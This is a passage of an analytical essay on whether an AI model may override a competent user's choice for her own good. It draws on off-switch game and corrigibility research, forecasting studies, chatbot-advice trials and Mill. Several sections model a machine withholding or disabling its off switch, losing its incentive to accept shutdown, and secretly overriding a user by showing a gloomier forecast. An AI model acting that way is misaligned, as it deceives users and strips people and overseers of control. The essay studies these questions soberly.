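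In the invented example, the assistant with a correlation of 0.6 would now override 37% of users instead of 16%, and the gain would fall from 0.025 to 0.002. With a correlation of 0.3, it would override 25% of users and leave people 0.028 points worse off on average than if it had always deferred. A perfect predictor would still produce a gain of 0.069. So the scale has to be most accurate where the predictions are weakest. The assistant would not detect the error, because it would be checking its results against the same questionnaire.

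Manski and Sheshinski prove that if someone misjudges the value of each option by at most a certain amount, then chooses the option that looks best, the loss is at most twice that amount. They apply this to people choosing for themselves, but the proof works equally well for an assistant choosing on someone's behalf. The result is reassuring only if one knows how large the errors can be. Manski and Sheshinski doubt that planners know this, and they argue that economists who study paternalism should treat planners, like everyone else, as prone to error.

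### What a person's choice reveals

"Everything the assistant knows" also includes Ruth's decision to go ahead after hearing the forecast. That decision is evidence about D, because she may know something about herself that is not in her messages.

How much weight it deserves depends on how well people choose. Manski and Sheshinski compare a planner who picks one option for everybody with a policy of letting people choose for themselves, when people know things about their own situation that the planner doesn't. The planner can never do better than free choice if people choose perfectly, but may do better if they often choose badly. Suppose 70% of people in Ruth's position would do better to keep their pension and 30% would do better with the shop, and the assistant cannot tell which are which. If it blocks everyone, it is right 70% of the time. If the stakes are equal for both groups, free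 choice produces better results only if people choose correctly more than 70% of the time. But if the shop matters three times as much to the people it suits, free choice can be better even when people choose slightly worse than chance, as long as they are right more than 44% of the time.

### The off-switch game

AI safety researchers have studied the closely related question of whether a machine designed to benefit a person would let that person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, is unknown to it. It can act at once, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. It can also announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

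The robot aims only to maximise the human's utility, so if it acts without waiting, it does so for her own good. In Ruth's case, the action is blocking the shop, and waiting means telling her the plan and accepting her veto.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first assume that the human is rational, in the sense that she switches the robot off exactly when U is negative. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, because she allows the action if it is good for her and stops it if it is bad. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

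The benefit of waiting follows the same formula as the table above. Suppose the robot's belief about U is normally distributed with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so acting looks like a good idea. Waiting for a rational human's verdict is then worth 0.084 more than acting at once. This equals the gain in the last row of the table, because her verdict takes the place of the perfect prediction. As the robot learns more about her by other means, its uncertainty shrinks and so does the benefit of waiting. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the benefit is only 0.0013.

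This hardly matters if the human is rational, since a tiny reason to wait is still a reason, but it matters a great deal once the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine that is certain of U will wait only for a perfectly rational human, because waiting for anyone else can only let in errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains a similar proof. If the machine is certain and the human sometimes errs, the expected value of waiting is a weighted average of the better and worse outcomes, so the machine does better by choosing the better outcome itself.

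For less extreme cases, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief is normally distributed. To get the incentive to wait, they multiply the variance of that belief by a measure of how closely the human's decisions track what is good for her, then subtract the size of the robot's best guess times the probability that she goes against it. A simpler model of error shows how large these effects can be. Suppose Ruth decides as if by coin toss in a certain share of cases and correctly in the rest, and the assistant's best guess is that blocking her would bring her 0.3 points. If the standard deviation of the assistant's belief is 0.5, waiting is worthwhile as long as that share is below 36%. If the standard deviation is 0.15, the share has to be below 0.8%, a standard that hardly anyone meets.

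Their own example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Few people would disagree. But in this model the toddler and Ruth differ only in how often they err and how much the machine knows. The model has no point at which a person becomes competent and gains the right to decide, so as the car learns more, it would justify withholding the switch from more adults.

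A designer might try to keep the machine deferential by keeping it uncertain. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot less certain than its evidence warrants produces less value for the person it serves, which on the wellbeing ground is a reason against doing this. They also acknowledge that their model treats the human's decision as the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. An assistant with access to Ruth's correspondence has many other sources.

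Later papers vary the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the normal distribution and the original model of human error, which it describes as typically unrealistic, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics whatever the beliefs and errors are like. In the original game, the human has all the information the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, lets their information differ. It finds that the robot always defers if the human has all of its information, and has no incentive to defer if it has all of the human's. The assistant therefore has a reason to defer to Ruth's veto only if she knows something relevant that it does not.

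Other critics argue that a machine might not defer to a person even when it is uncertain. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the machine might not value learning, and that even if it does, it might not be certain that it would learn the person's actual preferences. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs scenarios in which a machine loses its incentive to obey a shutdown command because a programmer made an error in the range of goals it considers possible. This is a serious weakness in a safeguard, since people most need to stop a machine when its designers have made a mistake.

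However, some of the assistant's uncertainty may last, and with it some of its reason to defer. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an assistant that learns only from a person's choices may never become certain of her goal, even if she chooses perfectly, because the same choice can be best under two different goals. For example, Ruth's request for small premises near her home fits a wish for independence and a wish for company equally well. But the assistant could simply ask her which she wants.

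### Should robots be obedient?

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns about a person over time from the orders she gives. She knows what she values but sometimes gives an order that does not serve it. The robot decides whether to carry out each order or do something else. The paper defines the "autonomy advantage" as the extra value that the robot produces for her, on average, compared with always following orders.

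A robot that makes the best use of its information never does worse for a person, on average, than a robot that always obeys her. It is perfectly obedient only if she is rational. As it learns, it obeys less often, and eventually it follows only the orders that are best for her. The worse she is at giving orders, the more she gains in the long run from a robot that disobeys, though the robot also takes longer to learn from her erratic orders.

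All this assumes that the robot has the right model of the human. Milli and colleagues test this assumption in simulations where a person chooses among ten actions and cares about ten features of them. If the robot's model includes extra features that she doesn't care about, the robot is more obedient than it should be but still does better than one that always obeys. If the model leaves out features she does care about, the robot disobeys too much and can do worse than one that always obeys. An assistant whose model includes Ruth's income and mood, but not what it means to her to run something of her own, would treat her request as a mistake.

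They suggest a partial remedy. For the first ten orders, the robot obeys and checks how often its own estimate of the human's preferences would have led it to do the same thing. If the match is poor, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot does better than one without the check when its model is missing features, and equally well when it isn't. The check works with a simple estimation method that picks the preferences that best explain the orders. This method also still works when the robot misjudges how error-prone the human is, whereas the theoretically optimal method does not.

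Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually "intelligently decide when to follow orders", but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime. That is sound advice for systems with poor models of their users, but this reason for deference lapses as prediction improves. A company could make an assistant more obedient by adding the value of deciding for oneself to its model. The assistant would then help Ruth in more cases, but it would still weigh that value against the model's other features, and a bad enough forecast for the shop would outweigh it.

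## Whether AI systems predict a person's good better than the person does

The forecast about Ruth's fabric shop is hypothetical. Whether any real AI system can judge what is good for a person better than she can is an empirical question, and the relevant studies measure several different things.

### Four things a system might predict

An assistant with years of Ruth's messages could predict what she will choose, such as whether she will sign a lease, or what she will approve of, such as whether she will rate its advice highly. It could also predict how she will feel on a given day in the shop, or how her life will go over the following years, including her feelings, health, money and friendships, and whether she finds her work worth doing.

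What a person chooses, approves of or briefly enjoys can be bad for them. After a quarrel, a man may choose to send his brother an angry message, approve of the assistant that drafted it, and feel better for an hour, but lose his relationship with his brother.

The contingency objection requires a prediction of D, the effect of an override on a person's wellbeing. Her feelings are evidence about D, and if wellbeing consists of pleasant feelings, a forecast of them over her whole life would be enough. Predicting her choices is much less useful. Even if the assistant were certain that Ruth would open the shop, it would have learnt very little about whether the shop is good for her.

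The objection also depends on the system knowing something that the person's own judgment misses. Ruth can be wrong about how she will feel in three years, so a system could predict that better than she does, but it could hardly know better than she does what she has just chosen.

### How well people forecast their own feelings

Psychologists have found that people make consistent errors in affective forecasting, the prediction of their own emotional reactions. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe an impact bias, a tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect one's feelings. One cause is focalism, thinking about the event and forgetting everything else that will be going on. Ruth pictures the bolts of cloth and the regular customers, but not the tax returns or her bad knee. People also fail to foresee how quickly they will make sense of events, especially bad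 ones, so they recover sooner than they expected.

Gilbert and Wilson (2009), in *Why the brain talks to itself*, trace such errors to how people make forecasts. The brain simulates the future event, and the person's emotional reaction to the simulation becomes the forecast.

This evidence does not show which option a person should take, though people often read it as a case for paternalism. If Ruth overestimates how happy the shop would make her, she probably also overestimates how miserable she would be if it failed, or if she stayed at the appointments desk. Because the impact bias inflates all of these predictions, it does not establish whether her choice is wrong. It even weakens the case for stopping her, because she would recover from a failed shop sooner than she or a cautious friend might expect.

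Gilbert (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, reports two experiments, run with three colleagues, on forecasting better by ignoring one's imagination and asking someone who has already had the experience. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes the designs in detail. In one experiment, 33 female students each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men, after predicting how much they would enjoy it. Some made the prediction from the man's profile and photograph, and others only from another woman's report of how much she had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman then received the information she had lacked, so all of them knew the same things before the date. Having the other woman's report instead of the profile and photograph halved the gap between predicted and actual enjoyment.

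In the other experiment, 88 students wrote a story and expected to be assigned one of three personality types based on it. Half read full descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about each. The others learnt only how another student had felt when assigned the least flattering type. The researchers then assigned that type to everyone. Students who knew only the other student's reaction made prediction errors 63% smaller than those who had read the descriptions.

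Most women in the dating experiment did not believe this. Seventy-five percent thought the profile would have given them the better prediction, and 84% would have preferred it for a future date.

The experiments are small, with only 25 people in the dating one according to the abstract, and the events were brief. The person made the forecast in every case, so the experiments compare two kinds of information, not two forecasters. An assistant that knows how other people felt after opening a small shop can tell Ruth, and telling her is part of deferring to her. The finding supports overriding her only if she hears this and wrongly ignores it. People may well do that, but there are milder remedies than overriding them. Walsh and Ayton (2009) describe earlier work on forecasts about illness, in which exercises that drew people's attention to how they would adapt reduced their bias.

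A stranger's report is also a good guide only if people react alike. In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), Gilbert predicts that if two random people ranked all human experiences from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99%. The article concedes that the method fails where reactions vary widely, as when people are asked their favourite number. Nearly everyone prefers being warm to being cold, but running a shop at 58 suits some people and makes others wretched, so the average report is less informative about Ruth.

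The later paper *Accuracy and artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) re-examined how much of the bias in people's forecasts of their feelings is real and how much comes from the methods used to find it. Levine and colleagues argue that people can predict quite accurately how intensely they will feel about an event but overestimate its effect on their feelings in general, and that asking a clearer question reduces this error. This matters for Ruth because the objection concerns her life in general. She could be right that she will love the shop whenever she thinks about it but wrong about how much happier it will make her during the rest of the week.

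Lench, who co-wrote that critique, later wrote that accuracy varies considerably. Tomlinson, Carmichael and colleagues (2010), in *Affective Forecasting and Individual Differences*, asked people in three studies to predict how happy they would be after entering or ending a romantic relationship. Their predictions were generally inaccurate, but how inaccurate they were about entering one depended on how anxious they tended to be about attachment. An assistant might therefore learn which of its users forecast badly, but these studies cannot show whether it would forecast better than they do, because they measured only human error.

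### Simulating individuals from interviews and surveys

The best-known attempts to predict individuals with AI are digital twins, language models that are given one person's answers to many questions and then answer new questions as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises work by Park and colleagues, who built such twins from interviews and surveys. They scored each twin by dividing its accuracy by the person's consistency when answering the same questions two weeks later. A score of 1 means the twin predicts someone's answers as well as that person's earlier answers do.

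Twins built from interviews and surveys scored 0.86 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about attitudes and behaviour. Twins built only from demographic facts such as age and sex scored 0.74, so most of the accuracy was available without very personal information. The score was 0.66 on economic games, in which people make choices about money. This result is the closest to Ruth's case because it concerns choices.

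The public dataset Twin-2K-500 contains more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 people. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), basic digital twins built from it predict people's answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the accuracy people achieve in matching their own earlier answers, and reproduce about half of the behavioural effects tested. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaced the raw survey transcript with a learned summary, which raised the share of exactly correct answers from 57% to 62% in one wave of the survey and from 56% to 63% in another. The model was small and still got more than a third of the answers wrong.

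*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) is more pessimistic. It reports that twins capture individual thinking only slightly better than a model that knows nothing about the person. The twins' answers vary less than people's answers do, and they are more rational and better informed. That extra rationality and knowledge would be dangerous in an assistant that overrides people. A twin of Ruth would tend to keep the pension because a well-informed, cautious person would, and the assistant could then mistake the difference between Ruth's choice and her twin's for evidence that Ruth had made an error.

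These tests cannot show that a system knows a person's good better than she does, however accurate twins become. They treat her own answers as correct, so a twin can at best match them as often as she would if asked the same questions again.

The same holds for *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), the study that comes closest to wellbeing. It had four language models estimate the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries and compared the results with those of ordinary statistical methods. The models systematically misjudged people in poorer countries with little online presence. But they were predicting how satisfied people already said they were, so the study doesn't show whether they could predict how, for example, changing jobs would affect any of those people.

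### Predicting what patients would want

Medicine has long involved predicting on someone's behalf. When patients can't decide for themselves, a relative usually tries to choose what the patient would have chosen, which lawyers and ethicists call substituted judgment. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* contrasts this with the best-interest standard, under which the relative picks whatever best promotes the patient's wellbeing. That standard requires predicting how the patient's life will go rather than what the patient would have chosen.

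Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that it would use surveys of many people about hypothetical treatments to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want, based on traits such as age, religion and education. More recent proposals would train a language model on the patient's own messages and records.

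The case for these tools is that relatives are bad at guessing patients' preferences. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* calls relatives often inaccurate, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that they do no better than chance. But the second paper also acknowledges that research has not yet shown whether AI predicts patients' preferences better or worse than relatives do. It adds that about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably, which limits any forecast based on what a patient said in the past.

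Even a completely successful predictor would do little to support the objection. The predictor is compared with a relative's judgment because the patient cannot speak, whereas anyone who wants to know Ruth's preference can ask her.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, raises a dilemma about the personalised tools that also applies to Ruth. If a patient's records contain real evidence of what they wanted, people can read that evidence directly, with its context. If the records contain none, the model's prediction is based on what similar people want but presented as the patient's own view. If Ruth's messages show that she has been lonely whenever she worked alone, the assistant can quote them to her. If they don't, its forecast about her is really a forecast about people like her. A defender of prediction can reply that a model may combine thousands of small clues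 that no one could usefully read out. That is possible, but then neither Ruth nor anyone else can check the forecast until the results come in.

### What happens to people who take a chatbot's advice

The studies described so far only tested predictions. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) measured how people fared after talking to an AI about a personal problem. The researchers, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems, recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the British population. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the groups and also randomised whether the chatbot saw their personal details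 and questionnaire answers. Everyone reported on their mood and wellbeing before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later.

At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice. The chatbot also gave the control group advice about hobbies, and 59.5% of them said they had followed it. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice.

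Participants' lives did not measurably improve as a result. Straight after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of wellbeing than those who had chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the two groups' scores were level. Participants who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. The advice may not be the cause, since people who are ready to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. In every group, 6 to 8% got noticeably worse on short scales for depression or anxiety, so the advice does not seem to have harmed a subgroup that the averages would miss.

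The trial's results on access to personal details bear most directly on the objection. Access raised the share of participants who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and wellbeing at follow-up was slightly higher than with the impersonal version. But even the personalised advice did no better than talking about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues think the details more likely offset the harm of dwelling on a problem than made anyone better off.

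The trial was limited to one conversation with a model that newer ones have since surpassed. Its information about users came from a questionnaire instead of years of messages, and a filter removed harmful advice. Participants reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice. The chatbot was advising people, not trying to forecast and compare two futures. The trial does show that a popular chatbot with some knowledge of its users could influence three-quarters of them without making them better off than small talk would, but it does not show that AI systems cannot know what is good for someone.

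If most people follow a trusted assistant's advice, as the high rate of compliance suggests, an assistant that could predict their good would achieve most of the gain by telling them what it predicts. An override could add something only for people who, like Ruth, hear the advice and reject it.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version had access to earlier conversations, one had a summary of a long intake survey, and one had neither. People's sense that the chatbot was competent, useful and close to them depended more on repeated use than on the information it had about them. The trial measured attitudes and willingness to share information, so it doesn't show whether the better-informed versions gave better advice. Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial in which giving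 a chatbot access to past conversations had no effect on emotional health but made users more likely to see it as a friend.

Some results are more encouraging. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that people felt happier just after talking to a chatbot than after writing about the same topics in a journal. But this measures only passing feeling, and in the British trial the improvement faded within weeks. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of an app whose chatbot guides American students through exercises drawn from wellbeing research. A benefit from such an app would show that the exercises work, which doesn't require the app to know better than a student whether she should change her degree.

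### Why approval is a poor substitute

Approval can be a poor proxy for how people's lives turn out, but it is a tempting one because companies can collect it in seconds instead of waiting years. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts rated advice from language models higher on effectiveness and warmth than the most popular replies on Reddit. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on nearly every measure. But personal advice from GPT-4o left people no better off than a chat about hobbies.

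Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a more worrying mismatch in real use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. Another model rated each conversation for its potential to disempower the user by distorting their beliefs about reality, making moral judgments for them, or taking over decisions that depend on their values. An example of the last is a user who repeatedly asks the assistant to write messages to a partner and sends them word for word.

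Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, serious potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software. The risk is greatest in the personal decisions where an assistant might consider overriding someone.

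Sharma and colleagues then looked at a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three types of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted on the assistant's words or judgments against their own values, often with expressions of regret. But ratings stayed above average when there were signs that users had taken on false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

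An assistant that learnt what is good for people from such ratings would learn to do things that some of them later regret, and it would learn nothing from people who never noticed anything wrong. Secret overrides are an extreme case, because Ruth's ratings would make hiding the cheaper premises look like a success.

Training does not reliably correct the problem. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Such models score possible responses so that developers can train an assistant towards the better ones. On 360 prompts written to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies, picking the responses the model scored highest did not make such replies much more or less common.

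These ratings come from users who chose to give them, and they apply to whole conversations. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also allow that some people may want to hand decisions over, which need not be a mistake. The study supports neither side of the argument about overrides, because it suggests that people sometimes misjudge what is good for them and that the assistant often helped them do so. In the most common form of distorted belief, the assistant gave users the confirmation they were looking for.

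### Which decisions the evidence covers

The premise has its best support for short, common experiences that many people have just had and react to in similar ways, such as an evening class or a minor medical procedure. For these, other people's reports can predict a person's reaction better than the person can by imagining it, and an assistant could collect far more reports than a person could by asking around. The claim about AI systems is inferred from small experiments on human forecasters. The stakes in these cases are also usually low, and passing the reports on to the person would normally be enough.

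An assistant may also know better when a person has already chosen a goal and needs only facts, such as which of two pension schemes charges less. Even here, caution is sensible. After a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people worked through medical scenarios, a doctor on the research team warned that asking a language model about symptoms can be dangerous (University of Oxford, 2026). But this knowledge concerns the means to a person's ends, and people seldom insist on the more expensive scheme once they have seen the charges.

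For large and rare decisions, such as leaving a career, marrying or opening a shop, the premise has no direct support. People forecast badly in these cases, but none of these studies shows a system forecasting better, and none measures the difference between the life a person chose and the one she gave up. The correlation r between a system's forecasts and D is therefore unknown for these decisions. It could be close to zero or already high enough to be useful, and newer models with access to years of someone's messages may do much better than those in the trials.

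### A trial that would settle it

A direct test would compare the system's judgment with the person's where they disagree. Researchers could recruit people who are considering the same kind of decision, such as whether to leave a job and start a business. Each person would predict her life satisfaction one and three years later under both options, and the system would do the same from her records. She would then see its forecast and could change her mind. If she still disagreed with the system and was willing to accept the result, a coin toss would decide. If the people who got the system's choice were doing better three years later than those who got their own, the premise would hold for that kind of decision.

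The trial would need many participants. Suppose that life satisfaction has a standard deviation of two points on a ten-point scale, and that the system's choice improves it by 0.3 points. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 700 people in each group to detect this reliably. If one person in five still disagreed with the system after hearing its advice, and one in ten of those accepted the coin toss, researchers would have to recruit about 70,000 people.

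People who let a coin decide are also likely to be unsure, and Ruth is not. Because they consent, the trial would leave out the harm of being overridden, including anger and loss of trust. Researchers would have to estimate that harm separately and subtract it.

The company would have replaced the model by the time the results arrived. Researchers could solve this problem by tossing the coin for every willing participant, including those who agreed with the system. They could then give the original records to each new model and check whether people had done better when the coin matched that model's recommendation, provided that the model had no access to data on how their lives turned out.

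## Mill's reasons for leaving people to choose

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known case for letting competent adults run their own lives. Its central rule, which commentators call the liberty principle, is that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, never for that person's own good. The rule covers self-regarding conduct, Mill's term for conduct that does not directly harm others without their consent. Ruth's fabric shop falls under it because she is competent and nobody else depends on her pension.

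Mill gives several reasons for the liberty principle, and an assistant that forecasts people's lives well would weaken some of them much more than others.

### Who knows best

In chapter 4, Mill argues that each person cares more about their own wellbeing than anyone else does, and knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances. Other people have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong. Even when the presumptions are right, others may misapply them to an individual.

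Mill argues against interference on the ground that outsiders know how things usually turn out but little about the particular person. This is a fair description of neighbours, magistrates and the public. An assistant with years of Ruth's messages has much more information about her, even if part of its forecast still comes from people like her. The contingency objection is that Mill's reasoning supports interference once somebody knows enough about the individual.

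Scholars disagree about how much of Mill's case rests on this reason. Part of the dispute is over Dworkin's question of how a utilitarian could allow no exceptions to a ban on paternalism. Turner (2013), in *The absolutism problem in On Liberty*, proposes that Mill was thinking about who should decide. On this "competence view", whoever is most likely to judge best in a domain should have authority over it, and in a person's own affairs that is always the person herself. She will often decide badly, but it would always be irrational to hand the decision to someone even less likely to get it right.

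Turner (2020), in *The Arguments of On Liberty*, supports this reading with Mill's other political proposals. Mill wanted local authorities to settle purely local business because central government lacks detailed knowledge of local people and things. In an 1865 letter, he wrote that one civilised country should not interfere in another's internal affairs because it has no chance of understanding them properly. He favoured extra votes for educated people and a small commission of experts to draft laws. He also thought it foolish for voters to extract pledges from representatives they had elected for their better judgment, and asked whether it would help to set "a less wisdom to dictate to a greater".

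If Turner is right, this reason gives Ruth authority only because she is the most competent judge available. If a machine became a better judge of her good, the same rule would give the authority to the machine, and Mill's remark about wisdom would apply to Ruth giving orders to her assistant.

One good forecast would not be enough to transfer authority to the assistant. On Turner's reading, Mill assigns authority by domain, so the assistant would have to be the better judge of Ruth's affairs in general, or of some recognised part of them such as her finances. But the scheme does not specify how narrow a domain can be. Mill divided government into many parts, each with its own most competent authority, and someone could divide a life in the same way until the domains were nearly as small as single decisions.

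Competence in Mill's sense also includes good intentions. He followed the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham in thinking that an official must want to serve the public as well as know how. His main organisational argument for democracy rests on this. Ordinary citizens may know less about policy than their rulers, but rulers who do not answer to them will eventually serve themselves, so the people must keep ultimate control. By the same argument, Ruth should be able to overrule even an expert assistant, because it belongs to a company with interests of its own. For real products, that is a better argument than the claim that she knows best. But it loses its force if an assistant demonstrably serves her interests, as the one in the example does.

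Turner accepts that Mill overstated the case. In a passage of the 2013 paper that Riley quotes, he says Mill should have seen that ordinary rational adults are not always the most competent judges of their own good. In the later paper, he suggests that, in light of modern psychology and behavioural economics, Mill could drop the competence argument for an absolute rule and keep the rest of his case for liberty.

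Riley (2024), in *Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem*, thinks Mill never held the view that Turner excuses him for. The same chapter of *On Liberty* describes competent adults who behave like fools, and lists faults that harm only the person who has them, though others may justly think less of him for them. So Mill already knew, without behavioural economics, that other people sometimes judge a man's good better than he does. Turner could answer that a fool may still judge his own life better than any of his neighbours can. Even so, the passages make it hard to believe that Mill rested an exceptionless rule only on people's knowledge of their own good.

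The contingency objection does not depend on whether Turner or Riley is right. If Turner is right, the rule holds only while nobody else is the better judge. If Riley is right, Mill did not rely on people's superior knowledge to rule out every interference, so we cannot rely on it for that now. Ruth's example assumes that the assistant knows better than she does whether the shop will be good for her. Taken alone and applied to that decision, the appeal to superior knowledge supports stopping her.

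### Correcting people's biases while leaving them free

Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, starts from the same idea about knowledge but reaches a milder conclusion. He reads Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek as defending freedom of choice mainly because they think the chooser knows best. He proposes "Choice Engines", AI systems that would help people overcome poor information and common biases. The law might authorise or even require them. They would reduce what economists call internalities, the costs people impose on their future selves, as when a man buys a cheap car and pays too much for petrol over the next ten years.

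The engines would leave people free to choose. Sunstein argues that consumers care about different things, which is a reason to preserve a high degree of freedom, and that a personalised system can respect those differences. He also expects abuses and wants legal safeguards, because self-interested companies could use the engines to exploit biases instead of correcting them. Sunstein (2025), in *Brave new world?*, adds that the engines may have biases of their own, including some that nobody can anticipate.

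An engine of this kind would explain its forecast to Ruth, perhaps list keeping the pension first, and let her cash it in if she insisted. That counts as deference, provided the engine is open about what it recommends and leaves out nothing relevant. But while the variety of people's values is a good reason for a government that doesn't know what each person values to let them choose, it is a much weaker reason for a system that knows what Ruth values. Sunstein also connects freedom of choice with autonomy and dignity. Those might justify giving her the last word whatever the engine knew, but they are not claims about who knows best.

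People who rely only on the claim about knowledge can go further than Sunstein does. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026), he writes that coercive paternalists believe research on human error undermines Mill's principle and greatly strengthens the case for mandates and bans. His own camp uses the same research to justify warnings, reminders and automatic enrolment. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that such nudging foreshadows a temptation to be ruled by technology, and that AI is rapidly increasing this temptation.

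In his reply to Sunstein in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord objects that Sunstein keeps Mill's argument about knowledge but drops his argument about character. Sunstein himself remarks that the words of *On Liberty* are about knowledge but its music is romantic, and McCord accuses him of then considering only the words.

McCord describes a woman who accepts an engine's recommendation for a car. She may well get a better car than she would have chosen, but she has not weighed the options or asked herself what she wants. This hardly matters if she does it once. But if she does it for every important choice over ten years, McCord expects her capacity to judge to weaken so much that she could still refuse the engine's advice but would have no judgment of her own to put in its place. The process also reinforces itself, because the more the engine outperforms her, the more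 sensible it is to rely on it, and the less practice she gets.

He also argues that because the engine steers people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased, someone has to decide what counts as a bias. Suppose Ruth would accept a poorer old age in exchange for five years of running her own shop. A designer could treat that as a preference to respect or as short-sightedness to correct, and records of her behaviour fit both readings equally well. An apparently better forecast may therefore partly reflect a different view of what makes her life good.

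But McCord's worry about character also applies when nobody is overridden. The woman who bought the car asked for honest advice, got it and took it, all of which a deferential assistant would allow. If good advice makes people worse at judging, a company could follow a strict policy of deference and still do the damage he describes.

### Choosing as practice

Mill's argument about character, in chapter 3 of *On Liberty*, is that people use perception, judgment and self-control when they make a choice, and that these abilities, like muscles, "are improved only by being used". Someone who follows custom makes no choice and gets no practice. Turner calls this the educative argument and considers it the book's central argument. It fits Mill's wider view that the most important test of an institution is how much it improves the people who live under it.

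An override takes away part of the exercise of choosing. An open refusal comes after Ruth has read the figures, asked about rent and made up her mind, so she loses what would have come next, such as signing a lease, ordering too much velvet in the first month and learning to order less. Mill thought people correct their mistakes through discussion and experience, and the refusal leaves her with only discussion. A secret override also spoils the discussion, because she learns something false about small shops from the gloomier forecast and concludes that her own good sense saved her from opening one.

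Better forecasts would not give her this practice, just as a faster calculator does not teach a child long division. If the assistant regularly overrode people's choices, they might also think less carefully, because they would expect it to catch any serious mistake.

The best evidence about AI and practice comes from schools. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with a GPT-4 assistant that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a version designed to protect learning by giving hints instead of answers, and a third had no AI. During practice, grades were 48% higher with the ordinary assistant and 127% higher with the tutoring version than without AI. Once the tools were taken away, students who had used the ordinary assistant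 scored 17% lower than those who had never had one, apparently because they had relied on it too heavily. The safeguards in the tutoring version largely prevented this harm.

Later findings are similar. FutureEd cites *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper that has not been peer reviewed, as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that produces learning. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, found that AI can help students direct their own learning when it is designed not to supply answers and to emphasise strategy and reflection.

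These results concern schoolwork, where there is a right answer and another exercise the next day. Neither is true of choosing whether to open a shop at 58. The studies support the general claim that people who let a machine do a task get worse at it or fail to improve. They support only by analogy the claim that judgment about one's own life works the same way.

The student results are also awkward for anyone who defends deferring to people's choices. The students who ended up worse off had asked for answers and got them. The version of the assistant that protected students withheld, for their own good, what many of them wanted. This is normal for teenagers preparing for an exam. But if the reason for deferring to adults is that choosing develops their faculties, an assistant should sometimes refuse to choose for an adult who would like it to. Users who send their partners messages that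 Claude wrote, word for word, might learn more from an assistant that made them write their own. Mill's argument from practice can therefore support interference as well as rule it out.

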